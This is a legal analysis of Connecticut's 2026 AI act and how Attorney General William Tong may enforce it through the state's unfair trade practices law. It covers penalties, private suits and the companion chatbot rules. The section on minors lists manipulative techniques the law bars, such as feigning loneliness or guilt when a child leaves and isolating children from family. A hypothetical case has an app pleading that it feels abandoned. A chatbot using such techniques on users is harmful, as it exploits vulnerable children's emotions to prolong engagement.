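# How Connecticut Attorney General William Tong Plans to Enforce the State's 2026 AI Act

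## The attorney general, the act and the trade practices law behind it

The Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, a 2026 state law, sets rules for several uses of artificial intelligence, including companion chatbots, hiring software, paid AI subscriptions and AI-generated images. The legislature passed it as Senate Bill 5, and it became Public Act 26-15. Attorney General William Tong, whose office is its main enforcer, calls it the CART Act. The first duties took effect on 1 October 2026, and the last begin on 1 January 2028. The legislature made most of these duties enforceable through a 1973 consumer protection law, the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), instead of writing new penalties, so what Tong can do to a company that breaks the AI rules depends largely on the older law.

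### Tong and his office

Connecticut's attorney general is the state's chief civil lawyer. He sues on the state's behalf and defends it when others sue, while separate officials, called state's attorneys, prosecute crimes. In the cases he brings, he asks judges for orders and money. A consumer case usually starts with complaints or press reports, moves on to demands for documents, and ends in a settlement or a lawsuit. He can sue federal agencies as well as companies. In August 2026 the Connecticut Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a suit against Kalshi over unlicensed sports betting and, two days later, a temporary court order that Tong and a coalition of other states had won against a Postal Service rule on mail voting.

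Tong, a Democrat, has held the office since 2019 and sat in the state House of Representatives for the 12 years before that, according to Connecticut Public (2022). He also spent 18 years as a litigator, first at a large New York firm and then in Stamford, according to his State AG Report profile. The Brown Daily Herald's *Tong ’95 elected Connecticut’s first Asian-American attorney general* (2018) reported that he first won the office by a narrow margin of 5.7 percent.

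The election of 3 November 2026 was much easier for him. *Democrats poised to keep CT's constitutional offices* (Phaneuf and Lockhart, 2026) reported that night that the incumbents had kept all four lower statewide offices, including attorney general. With about 92.5% of the expected vote counted, *Tong wins third term as Connecticut attorney general* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) gave Tong 62.7% against 37.3% for the Republican John Bolton. Bolton had campaigned on ending the state's lawsuits against the Trump administration, so the result was hardly a vote on AI. But Tong did mention AI in his victory message, promising that Connecticut would lead other states in putting "guardrails and real protections around AI and data centers."

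Connecticut elects its attorney general to four-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. The new term runs from January 2027 to January 2031. Unless Tong leaves early, he will decide which cases to bring under the chatbot, employment notice and social media rules, none of which was in force on election day.

### How the act came about

Earlier AI bills had failed in the legislature, and the Senate rewrote much of Senate Bill 5 before it passed on 1 May 2026. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), dated 22 April, lists the changes. The Senate amendment removed a technology advisory board, a "safe harbor" program and the original provisions on synthetic digital content. It added the whole section on minors and social media, and a duty to embed information about origin in AI-generated media. The approval date printed on the act is 27 May,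 though some law firms give 2 June.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers much more than its title suggests. Many of its 39 sections, which run to 74 pages in total, have nothing to do with suing companies, such as those that set up an online "AI Academy", create a working group to propose further laws, and set standards for state agencies that buy AI systems. The table lists the parts that matter most to businesses, workers and consumers. The layoff date comes from the bill analysis, and the other dates come from the act itself.

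| Start date | What begins | Who must comply | Sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | Written notice of key terms, and written acceptance, for paid AI subscriptions | Companies that sell AI subscriptions to Connecticut residents | 1 |
| 1 October 2026 | Protection for whistleblowers | Frontier developers: those who train, or set out to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | 2 |
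| 1 October 2026 | Amendments to discrimination law: use of an automated tool is no defense | Employers | 13–14 |
| 1 October 2026 | Provenance data, meaning embedded information about a file's origin and alteration | Makers of public image, audio or video generators with more than one million monthly users | 15 |
| 1 October 2026 | Disclosure of whether layoffs relate to AI or other technological change | Employers that serve notice of plant closings and mass layoffs | 26 |
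| 1 January 2027 | Safety and disclosure rules for AI companions, with extra rules for minors | Operators of chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship | 4–6 |
| 1 January 2027 | Deadline for an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 2 |
| 1 October 2027 | Notices to workers and applicants about automated employment decision technology | Businesses that use the technology, with supporting duties for its developers | 7–12 |
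| 1 January 2028 | Limits on personalized feeds for minors, and health warnings | Social media platforms | 39 |

Sections 7 to 12, which cover employment, formally take effect on 1 October 2026, but their duties apply only to technology that a business deploys on or after 1 October 2027. Under the social media rules, by 1 March 2028 and every year after that, platforms must publish figures on parental consent, default settings and time spent. The attorney general will prescribe the form of those figures as well as enforce the duty to publish them.

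### What counts as unfair or deceptive

The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA) bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices in trade or commerce. "Trade" covers advertising, selling, renting or distributing almost anything of value in the state. The legislature did not define "unfair" or "deceptive", but told courts and the state's consumer protection commissioner to take guidance from how the Federal Trade Commission and the federal courts interpret the equivalent federal ban.

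Connecticut judges decide whether a practice is unfair using the cigarette rule, a test they took from the Federal Trade Commission. According to the case notes that the Connecticut General Assembly prints with the statute, a judge asks whether the practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it causes substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses. A practice can be unfair because it strongly meets one of these criteria or because it meets all three to a lesser degree. The state's Supreme Court has declined to hold that the statute requires a switch to a test based on substantial unjustified injury, and has left any change to the legislature.

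To prove deception, the state does not have to show that a company knew its statement was false. Omissions are harder to challenge, because a failure to disclose is deceptive only if the company had a duty to disclose. Much of the CART Act consists of these duties, such as telling a subscriber about usage limits or a job applicant about a scoring tool.

The legislature also declared violations of the AI rules to be unfair or deceptive practices in themselves, which lawyers call "per se" violations, so Tong can skip most of the argument about unfairness. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2023) gives the example of home improvement contractors, who automatically violate CUTPA when they break the contractor law. If a company sells an AI subscription without the required notice, the state has to prove that the notice was missing, but not that the omission was immoral or that anyone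 lost money.

Connecticut often uses this device. Wiggin and Dana's *2026 Legislative Session* (2026), a law firm's review of the year's changes, counts 15 new per se violations, on top of more than 109 statutes that already referred to CUTPA. The firm sees the AI provisions as new because older cross-references mostly added a CUTPA claim to existing rules, whereas here the legislature used CUTPA to enforce rules in fields that Connecticut had not regulated before.

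### Investigations, orders and penalties

CUTPA's investigative powers formally belong to the Commissioner of Consumer Protection, who heads a separate department. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, enter business premises at reasonable times and copy records. The commissioner can also serve an investigative demand, which requires a company to report relevant facts in writing, under oath if the demand specifies it. If a company ignores a subpoena or demand, the commissioner can ask a court to halt the relevant business activity, or to suspend an out-of-state corporation's authority to do business in Connecticut, until the company complies.

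A case can then take two routes. In one, the commissioner can hold an administrative hearing, order the company to stop, impose a civil penalty and order restitution (repayment to customers). The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Recommendations From the Department of Consumer Protection* (2026) raised the restitution ceiling from $10,000 for the amount involved to $25,000 per consumer, effective the day the first AI rules began.

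The other route leads to the Superior Court, and here the attorney general takes over. At the commissioner's request he can seek a temporary or permanent injunction, restitution and, in suitable cases, a receiver to take control of a defendant's assets. The court can add attorney's fees. It can also impose civil penalties, on two scales:

- up to $5,000 for each wilful violation of CUTPA;
- up to $25,000 for each violation of a restraining order or injunction.

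The $5,000 maximum has been in place since 1994, when the legislature raised it from $2,000. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Unfair Trade Practices* (2026), a supplement with the latest amendments to the chapter, does not change the penalty section, and an official bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) repeats both figures. The size of any penalty will depend on how a court counts violations. If a judge treated each of 10,000 subscriptions sold without notice as a separate violation, the maximum would be $50 million, but if the judge treated the defective sign-up page as a single violation, it would be $5,000, a trivial sum for a large AI company.

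A violation is also "wilful" if the company knew or should have known that its conduct broke the law, a lower standard than the word suggests. Tong's public advisory of 16 September 2026 on the new rules probably makes it harder for companies to plead ignorance, though no provision of CUTPA gives such advisories special weight. Frontier developers face a separate scheme under the whistleblower section, which is not enforced through CUTPA and caps penalties at $1,000 per violation.

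The legislature wrote that the attorney general "solely" enforces most of the CUTPA-based AI provisions, but under CUTPA he goes to court at the commissioner's request, and the commissioner is responsible for investigative support. The new wording may let Tong start a case without the commissioner's request. CUTPA supports that reading by preserving his powers under other statutes. Alternatively, "solely" may exclude only private plaintiffs and the commissioner's own hearings, in which case Tong still needs the request. Neither statute settles the question. It may never matter while the two offices cooperate, but a defendant could raise it in the first contested case.

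The public may also have to wait to learn what either office is doing. From October 2026, the commissioner can withhold records of a CUTPA investigation until it closes, instead of for at most 18 months. If no investigations become public in the first year, that would therefore be poor evidence that none had begun.

### The missing private lawsuit

A private right of action lets a harmed person sue under a law without waiting for the state. CUTPA has a strong one, in section 42-110g. Anyone who suffers an "ascertainable loss of money or property" from an unfair or deceptive practice can sue within three years for actual damages. The court may add punitive damages, attorney's fees and an injunction. Plaintiffs can bring a class action, which makes small losses worth a lawyer's time, and they have a right to a jury on most issues. The loss can be modest, and it is enough that a buyer got something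 different from what he or she bargained for. Emotional distress alone does not qualify, but the state's Supreme Court has allowed recovery for personal injuries that result directly from wrongful advertising.

The Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA)* describes the statute as "most commonly used as a private right of action", although the department also has jurisdiction over it.

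The legislature barred private suits under the act's sections on subscriptions, general AI companion safety, employment technology and provenance data. Only the attorney general can enforce these sections, section 42-110g does not apply to them, and nothing in them creates a private right of action. Wiggin and Dana call this a belt-and-suspenders approach and trace it to the state's 2022 data privacy law. By their count, the number of CUTPA provisions reserved to the attorney general rose from four to twelve in the 2026 session. They advise technology companies to worry less about reserves for private litigation and more about their relations with Tong's office. That advice is sensible, but the approach has a drawback for consumers, who cannot bring a case under these sections themselves if Tong declines it.

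Some private suits may still be possible. The formula bars them for violations of the AI provisions but does not mention ordinary deception, so a subscriber whom a company misled about its product could still try a normal CUTPA claim without relying on the CART Act. The section on AI companions and minors reserves enforcement to the attorney general but omits the two sentences, included in neighboring sections, that exclude section 42-110g and any private right of action. Wiggin and Dana still class it as enforceable only by the attorney general, and the word "solely" supports that reading, but a parent's lawyer could argue from the omission. By contrast, the firm lists a violation of the social media section as a per se CUTPA violation that the legislature did not reserve to the attorney general, which would expose platforms to private suits from January 2028.

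## What Tong said on 16 September 2026

Two weeks before the first AI rules took effect, Tong's office issued a press release to explain them. In the Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), Tong described the rules in two lists, one for a new privacy law and one for the CART Act, and added a statement about the AI industry and the federal government. He simplified the act in important ways and left out most of the duties that began on 1 October, so anyone who wants to know what his office can enforce, and from when, also needs to read the act.

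### The audience and the companion privacy law

The title addresses both consumers and businesses, but Tong began with consumers, who he said would "enjoy additional privacy rights" from 1 October. He treated AI as one privacy topic among several, alongside genetic data and facial recognition. The CART Act is only loosely a privacy law, because most of its duties concern how AI products behave or what companies must disclose about them. Personal data comes up mainly in the employment notices and the social media rules.

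The advisory first covers Public Act 26-64, a privacy law that the legislature passed as Senate Bill 4. It amends the Connecticut Data Privacy Act (CTDPA), the state's general privacy law, which Tong also enforces, and adds new laws on particular technologies. Like the CART Act, it became law in May 2026. Businesses had little time to adjust to an earlier set of amendments, which took effect only on 1 July, as the law firm Mintz noted in *Connecticut Adopts Far-Reaching Amendments To Its Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2026).

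Tong listed six changes, starting with surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set the price a particular customer sees. He mentioned "limitations" on the practice and disclosure duties for businesses that use personal data to set prices. *Third Time's the Charm*, a commentary on the law by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes a ban that applies to retail sellers, among others.

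Businesses that use facial recognition on their premises must put up legible signs with a link or QR code to their policy on the technology. Companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers face limits and consent rules, and their customers gain a property right in the sample and the result. The law also bans the sale of precise geolocation data. It narrows the definition of "publicly available" information and lets consumers demand that companies delete more data, including profiles built from public sources.

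The remaining item concerns data brokers, which trade in information about people who are mostly not their customers. Brokers must register with the Department of Consumer Protection by 1 January 2027. Tong did not mention the "accessible deletion mechanism" defined in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026). The mechanism lets a consumer send a deletion request to many brokers at once, which is probably more useful to most people than the registry. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Connecticut is the second state to combine the two.

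The penalties for brokers are also much clearer than those for most AI violations. According to Mintz's *Connecticut Overhauls Its Privacy Law* (2026), fines can reach $200 per day for each consumer. A violation that affected 10,000 people could therefore bring fines of up to $2 million a day, and a court would not need to decide what counts as one violation. From 2031, brokers must also pay for an independent audit every three years.

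Commentators disagree about how much the amendments change the privacy law. Mintz calls them far-reaching and expects other states to consider following them, while the Future of Privacy Forum finds the changes to the CTDPA less significant than those in two earlier bills. Their assessments differ partly in scope, because the rules on brokers and pricing are new laws rather than revisions of the CTDPA.

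Near the end of the advisory, Tong warned consumers that the CTDPA does not cover every business, because it has revenue thresholds and exempts some industries. The CART Act has no revenue threshold for operators of AI companions or for employers that use automated decision tools, so a two-person startup with a companion app has to follow the chatbot rules even if the CTDPA does not cover it.

### Seven items from the CART Act

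Tong called the CART Act "one of the most comprehensive" AI laws in the country. He then listed seven of its rules under two headings, "Chatbots and Kids" and "AI and Employment". The table shows his summary beside the text that the General Assembly passed.

| Tong's summary | The act | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that offer chatbots to children need a protocol for chats that indicate a risk of self-harm | Every operator of an AI companion needs one, whatever the user's age, and it must also cover suicide and imminent physical violence | 1 January 2027 |
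| Chatbot platforms must offer parental controls | Operators must give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings | 1 January 2027 |
| Chatbots may not send harmful communications to children | Operators must take measures against specific kinds of output | 1 January 2027 |
| Chatbots cannot encourage children towards violence, substance abuse or disordered eating | Operators must take measures to prevent this, and to prevent encouragement of self-harm | 1 January 2027 |
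| Companies cannot allow romantic or sexual interactions with children, or manipulative techniques that keep them on the platform | Operators must take measures to prevent both | 1 January 2027 |
| Employers must give written notice when they use AI to make a decision that affects the terms of employment | Employers must give notice before the decision, even if the AI output is only a substantial factor in it, and must notify applicants too | 1 October 2027 |
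| Employers may not use AI to discriminate against employees | Use of an automated tool is no defense to a discrimination complaint, and the rule covers hiring | 1 October 2026 |

The first five rules apply only to AI companions, so the word "chatbots" makes them sound broader than they are. The legislature also wrote a long list of exceptions. A shop's customer service bot is exempt if the shop uses it for nothing else and does not market it as a companion. A video game character that can talk only about the game is also exempt. Tong could not act against either of them under these sections, though a parent who relied on the advisory might expect him to.

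Tong made the act's self-harm protocol requirement sound narrower than it is. He described a duty of "companies that offer chatbots to children", but the requirement appears in section 5, which protects users of all ages, while the special rules for minors are in section 6. A company that admits only adults could not lawfully offer an AI companion in Connecticut without a protocol, which it must also publish on its website. The advisory might lead such a company to conclude that it needs no protocol. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human. Tong left out this duty, which protects adults as well as children.

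The advisory also reads as if any harmful message to a child would break the law. Section 6 prohibits an operator from providing a companion to a user it knows or has reason to believe is under 18, unless it has measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed harms. One harmful reply could be evidence that the measures were too weak, but it would not prove a violation by itself. An operator also has a defense if it had reason to believe beforehand that the user was an adult. A press release for consumers can reasonably leave out these conditions, but they will matter a great deal in any lawsuit because the state would have to prove what the company knew and what the industry's standards were.

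In the employment list, Tong wrote of AI that is used "to make a decision", but the act's notice rule also applies when a manager makes the final decision, if the AI's score or ranking meaningfully alters the outcome. The act excludes some decisions that workers may think of as conditions of employment, such as those about scheduling and productivity monitoring.

The discrimination in his last item was mostly illegal already. An employer that rejected applicants because of their race or age broke Connecticut law before 2026, with or without software. The legislature made two changes that Tong didn't mention. It ruled out the software as a defense, and it allowed the commission that hears complaints, or a court, to consider whether the employer had tested the tool for bias, which may help careful employers.

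### One date for rules that start at different times

Tong's opening sentence gives 1 October 2026 as the date when the new rights begin, and neither list gives a later date for any of the AI provisions. Only the last of his seven items, the one on discrimination, applied on that day. The five chatbot rules were due three months later, and the employment notices a year later. The office did give a later date for data brokers, so it could have done the same for AI.

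The legislature also did not make Tong the enforcer of the discrimination rule, the only item that had taken effect. That rule amends an older law with its own complaint process, and the clause giving the attorney general sole power over the employment sections covers only the notices and the duties that support them. His office therefore could not yet use the CART Act's own enforcement clauses for anything on his list on 1 October.

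News coverage spread the single date further. The day after the advisory, the public radio station WSHU published Jeniece Roman's *New CT laws on data privacy and AI take effect next month* (2026), whose headline does not distinguish between the rules. On 28 September the nonprofit news site CT Mirror published Lockhart's *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1* (2026), another explainer on both laws. Both headlines are true of parts of the act. But the Danbury radio station WLAD, in *Nearly 100 Connecticut Laws Take Effect October 1*, told listeners that the new laws included disclosure rules for employers that use AI to screen applicants, a year before those rules take effect.

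Tong may not be to blame for that mistake, since the employment sections carry the earlier date in their headings. There was also a lot to keep track of, because nearly 100 state laws took full or partial effect that day, according to Sharp (2026) in *CT laws effective Oct. 1*. Still, the confusion matters in practice. An applicant rejected by software in November 2026 had no right to a notice under the act, and a complaint to Tong about the missing notice would have failed.

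### What Tong left out

Tong's omissions are harder to explain than the dates. He left out the rules on AI subscriptions, provenance data and frontier developers, although all three began at least partly on 1 October. He also left out the duty to disclose whether layoffs are related to AI.

The strangest omission from an advisory to consumers is the subscription rule. Before a company charges for an AI product, it must tell the buyer in writing about any usage limits and any right it keeps to reduce the service. Consumers can check this for themselves, and the rule applies to adults who pay for a chatbot today. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and subscribers who never hear of the rule are unlikely to complain when a company breaks it.

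The other two omissions are easier to understand. The provenance rule applies only to the makers of widely used AI generators, and the frontier developer rules mainly protect the developers' own employees, so few readers of a consumer notice would need either. Lawyers writing for businesses, however, covered both. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* gives the provenance duty its own heading. Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI Legislation Part 3* belongs to a series of three briefings on the act, the second of which covers frontier models and synthetic content.

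Davis Polk, a law firm with corporate clients, covered employment technology and companion chatbots together in its first briefing, and Tong chose the same two subjects. That overlap makes it less likely that he chose them to hint at his enforcement plans, since these parts of the act affect the most ordinary people. He introduced both of his lists with "include", so he did not present them as complete. A company that sells subscriptions would be unwise to feel reassured because he did not mention subscriptions.

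His emphasis had also changed since the spring. When the bill passed on 1 May, the title of the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Statement on Final Passage of Legislation* (2026) listed youth social media addiction before "Artificial Intelligence Harms". By September he had dropped the social media rules from his list. This was sensible because they do not start until 2028, though the same reasoning would have excluded the employment notices, which he included.

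### "Through legislation and litigation"

Tong's own statement is much angrier than the lists above it. He accused Big Tech of a "warp-speed arms race" to release more powerful and profitable technology, and said the companies know what they are doing is "reckless and potentially catastrophic". He said Connecticut was doing everything it could "through legislation and litigation". He said "Trump's Washington" was "unable and unwilling" to do the work, so the states had to keep their laws up to date.

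Tong had left out the part of the CART Act closest to this complaint, the section on frontier developers, which protects employees who report catastrophic risks. When he described what the new laws would achieve, he mentioned dangerous chatbots, privacy and unfair pricing but not employment, even though it was one of his two headings. He may care most about children and chatbots, but the statement is weak evidence of his priorities because it is only a few sentences in a press release.

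He repeated the slogan on 24 September, when he joined other attorneys general in a letter asking Congress to regulate AI. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) quoted him as calling Trump "worse than useless" and urging Congress to "wake up" and pass substantive rules. He said Connecticut was acting "through legislation and litigation on our own" but needed "coherent, cohesive leadership from Washington". On 16 September he had presented state action as the substitute for a federal government that would not act, but he now presented it as not enough. The two positions are compatible, but a company in Connecticut cannot tell from either which cases to expect.

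In the advisory, Tong told companies what the AI rules were, but he named no case and accused no company of breaking them. By "litigation" he may have meant cases that his office had already brought under older laws, rather than new lawsuits. His office had been more specific earlier in the year. In February, the title of the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Updated Report on Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2026) referred to "Active Investigations" into the safety of children and teenagers online. In July, one day after new privacy protections for minors took effect, he published *Attorney General Tong to Big Tech* (2026), whose full title included the words "Hooking Kids on Addictive Apps is Illegal in Connecticut".

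Tong also did not name a first target in his lists or his statement. On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, the most obvious candidate, alleging that ChatGPT endangers children and that the company misled consumers about its safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) does not list Connecticut among them. Those states relied on general consumer protection laws, so Tong would not have had to wait for the chatbot rules to start in January to bring a similar case under CUTPA.

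Tong did not publish a ranking of his priorities either. The order of his headings is the closest he came to one, and he did not promise to follow it. He also did not explain how his office would interpret the phrases likely to decide chatbot cases, such as "reason to believe" that a user is a minor, or measures that meet "industry standards". Operators had three and a half months to interpret these phrases before the rules took effect.

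Tong offered no grace period. The legislature allows him to give companies 60 days to correct employment notice violations that occur by the end of 2027, but does not require it, and he did not say whether he would. The chatbot and subscription sections do not provide for a correction period. He could still send a warning letter before suing under those sections, but companies have no right to one.

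## Chatbots and children

Five of the seven items on Tong's September list depend on the chatbot rules in sections 4 to 6 of the act, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The outcome of a case about a child will depend more on what the company knew about the child's age and which precautions it took than on what the chatbot wrote.

### Which chatbots count as companions

An AI companion is an AI system that people talk to in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like responses, and that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The relationship requirement was a late addition. On 2 April the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research described a broader definition, which covered AI models that simulate human conversation, except for certain business and productivity tools.

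An app sold as a virtual friend clearly qualifies. General assistants such as ChatGPT are harder to classify. One that remembers earlier chats and replies warmly seems to meet both conditions, even if most people use it for homework and recipes, because the test is whether it can sustain a relationship. Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of the act, warns that the companion rules may lead to age limits or major redesigns for "many market LLMs", the language models behind general chatbots. A company could claim the exception for productivity and research tools only if its chatbot had no other use.

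The legislature also excepted several products besides customer service bots and video game characters:

- smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to create emotional attachment;
- classroom tools that follow a curriculum and don't offer open-ended companionship;
- health care tools, such as medication reminders, that have no human-like features and do not try to meet emotional needs;
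- tools for a single topic or task, unless their main function is to discuss mental health.

Another exception protects companies that supply a model to someone else's app, as long as they do not "solely determine" how the app uses it. The exception is broad enough to cover a supplier that shares design decisions with the app's maker. If a small company builds a companion chatbot on a large AI lab's model, Tong would normally have to sue the small company rather than the lab.

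### Rules for every user

Section 5 requires a protocol for users who may hurt themselves or others. The companion must use "evidence-based methods" to detect messages that clearly indicate a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence. It must then refer the user to mental health resources, including the 988 lifeline. If the user expresses such a risk again, the companion must make a second referral, this time to mental health services and in line with clinical best practice. The protocol must also stop the companion from encouraging any of these acts.

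Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* (2026) notes that California and New York do not require the second referral. It may also be the hardest step to enforce. The Connecticut General Assembly defined a mental health service as one "provided by an operator", meaning the company behind the chatbot. Read literally, this definition would require the company to send a suicidal user to its own service. A court would probably reject that reading, but the drafting error gives a defendant an argument. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026) points out that the legislature also left "evidence-based methods" and "clinical best practices" undefined.

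The operator's other main duty is to disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person would take it for a human. The operator can either keep a written notice visible throughout the conversation or give a notice at the start of the day's first conversation and repeat it during continuous use, every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks some operators may use the hourly interval for everyone.

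Operators would have a good reason to use a permanent label, because it costs almost nothing and removes the risk of breaking the hourly notice rule by mistake. That rule applies to any user under 18, even if the operator could not have known the user's age. A company that reasonably took a 15-year-old for an adult could therefore break it by reminding her only every three hours.

### Extra rules for minors

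Section 6 applies when the operator knows, or has reason to think, that a user is a minor. The operator must have measures to prevent the harms Tong listed in September, as well as encouragement of self-harm. It must also prevent the companion from discouraging a child who wants help from a therapist or a trusted adult.

A companion may offer mental health services to a minor only if the operator designed it for that purpose and meets several conditions, including a statement at the start of every interaction that the companion is not a licensed professional. The April version of the bill also required peer-reviewed clinical trial data and supervision by a licensed professional, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. The legislature dropped both requirements.

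The most detailed part of section 6 is a list of eight manipulative techniques. The operator must prevent the companion from trying to prolong a child's use by:

1. prompting the child to use it for emotional support or companionship;
2. praising the child excessively;
3. imitating a romantic relationship or building a romantic bond;
4. feigning distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the child wants to end a chat, cut down or delete the account;
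5. isolating the child from family and friends, or fostering emotional dependence in other ways;
6. encouraging the child to keep things from parents or other trusted adults;
7. discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child should return often;
8. asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

A companion chatbot can praise a good essay without breaking the rule, because the rule covers only techniques "intended to extend interaction". A catch-all provision after the list also bars operators from "optimizing user engagement" in ways that disregard the other protections. This provision could apply to how a company trains and tests its product, as well as to what the chatbot writes.

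Under section 6 of the enacted law, the test is whether the operator's preventive measures meet or exceed industry standards. Summaries by Sidley and Davis Polk instead give a stricter test from the April version of the bill, which barred companies from offering a companion to minors if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion was capable of the listed harms. Hardly any general chatbot could pass that test, since a determined teenager can usually get a language model to produce something on the list.

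The new test is fairer to careful companies, but the legislature did not say what the standards are or who should write them. If most of the industry takes weak precautions, a defendant could argue that weak precautions are the standard. Tong could respond by citing a December 2025 letter, announced by his office, in which he and a coalition of attorneys general asked 13 chatbot companies for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. However, the letter shows what regulators want rather than what the industry does.

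Operators must also give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings. Section 6 does not require a parent's consent before a child uses a companion, and it gives parents no right to read the chats.

### An invented case, from complaint to court

Suppose in March 2027 a 15-year-old in New Haven tells her companion app she is going to bed. The app replies that it feels lonely and abandoned when she leaves, and she stays another hour. Her mother finds the chat and sends screenshots to Tong's office.

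The screenshots prove what the companion wrote, but most of the other evidence is in the company's files, so the attorney general's office would probably begin by requesting them. Bloomberg Law's *Minors' Data Protection Drives Connecticut Privacy Enforcement* (2026) reported that the office had relied more on requests for information than on violation notices in earlier cases about minors' privacy, because many of the issues were complex.

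If the company sells the app as a virtual friend, the state can easily show that it is an AI companion and that the girl used it for personal purposes in Connecticut. The state will probably have more trouble with her age. She may have entered a false birth date when she signed up, so that the company's records give her age as 19. But if she told the companion over the following weeks about her tenth-grade teacher and her plans for turning 16, the state would argue that these chats gave the company reason to believe she was a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum also thinks the phrase "reason to believe" may require operators to consider such clues.

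The company would argue under section 6 that it had reason to believe she was an adult before it provided the companion. The April version of the bill would have required the company to have "reasonably determined" her age, which seems to mean some kind of check. Under the enacted wording, a birth date typed into a form might be enough.

The legislature did not address a company that first has reason to believe a user is an adult and later has reason to believe she is a minor. If the company "provided" the companion only once, when the girl signed up, her false birth date could protect it permanently. If it provides the companion each time she opens the app, the defense fails once her chats reveal her age. A judge should prefer the second reading, because the first would let a company ignore anything a child told its chatbot after signing up.

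The state must then show that the company's preventive measures fell below industry standards. It could call an expert to compare the app with its competitors, and ask for the company's tests of how the companion reacts to a goodbye. The absence of such tests would help the state, but its case would be even stronger if the tests had revealed the pleading and the company released the app anyway.

The reply matches the fourth technique on the list almost exactly, but the state also has to address the word "intended". Software has no intentions in the legal sense, so a court would probably look for the company's. Instructions for the companion to discourage goodbyes would be strong evidence, as would an experiment to find which farewell messages kept users online longest. The company might say that the model produced the line unprompted, but that defense is risky because it suggests the company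 had nothing in place to prevent it.

The state would not have to prove that the girl came to harm or that her family lost money. It could also add simpler charges. If the app had no screen-time tools for parents, that alone would be a violation. The defense about adult users does not apply to that rule, though the state would still have to show reason to believe she was a minor. Tong might also use the state's privacy law, which has restricted addictive design features for minors since July, as the Connecticut Attorney General announced that month.

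If the state won, the court could order the company to keep minors off the app until it had adequate measures in place. For most companies that would matter more than a fine, because the size of the fine is uncertain. The maximum is $5,000 for each willful violation, and the legislature did not say what counts as one violation. Suppose the companion pleaded with the girl 12 times, and the company had 2,000 Connecticut users it had reason to believe were minors, with 30 sessions each. The maximum fine would be $60,000 if each plea to the girl counted as a violation, $10 million if each of those users did, and $300 million if each of their sessions did.

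| What the court counts | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to offer the app without adequate measures | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each plea to the girl | 12 | $60,000 |
| Each minor who received the companion | 2,000 | $10 million |
| Each session with one of those minors | 60,000 | $300 million |

The wording of section 6 favors counting violations by minor, because it forbids an operator to provide a companion "to a user" without the required measures. Counting by message fits poorly, since one bad reply does not break the rule. The state could argue for counting by session if the judge had already accepted that the company provides the companion again each time the girl opens the app. That reading would both defeat the company's defense and multiply its fine, so a judge might hesitate to adopt it.

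The April version would have raised the maximum penalty in these cases to $25,000 for each violation of the rules on minors. If violations were again counted by minor, the maximum total would have been $50 million. For breaches of the protocol or notice rules, it allowed up to $15,000 per day for each violation. New York's companion law also has penalties of up to $15,000 per day, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Daily penalties are easier to predict because both sides can count the days.

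### Whether the family can sue

The girl's mother might prefer to sue the company herself. She cannot sue under section 5, which expressly excludes private suits in two sentences. Section 6 lacks those sentences, so section 42-110g, the part of CUTPA that lets people sue, still appears to apply, even though the attorney general "solely" enforces the rules on minors.

Lawyers have given conflicting accounts of who can enforce the act's rules on minors. Soon after the bill passed, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote that the act "allows a private right of action" for violations of these rules. It gave no reason, and later on the same page wrote that the attorney general has "exclusive authority" over them. The firm may have been working partly from the April version of the bill, which expressly let minors and their parents sue within three years for actual and punitive damages.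 The firm also wrote that whistleblowers have a right to monthly updates, which the legislature had replaced with "reasonable" ones.

Sidley disagrees, writing that the law has no private right of action. Davis Polk and the Future of Privacy Forum agree with Sidley about the companion rules. But none of the three discusses the missing sentences, and Sidley's statement covers the whole act, including the social media rules, under which other lawyers think families can sue. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research did notice a difference. In its April analysis of the amended bill, it wrote that the attorney general alone enforces all the companion rules, but it mentioned the bar on private suits only for the protocol, the notices and the ban on claiming to be human.

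The mother's lawyer would argue that the legislature repeatedly excluded section 42-110g elsewhere in the act, so it must have had a reason for leaving it in place here. The company would answer that "solely" has its ordinary meaning, and that the legislature removed an express right to sue from this section. The company has the better argument, because it is hard to see what "solely" would add if parents could sue under section 6, while the missing exclusion could easily be a drafting oversight. But the mother's argument is respectable, and only a court or an amendment can settle the question.

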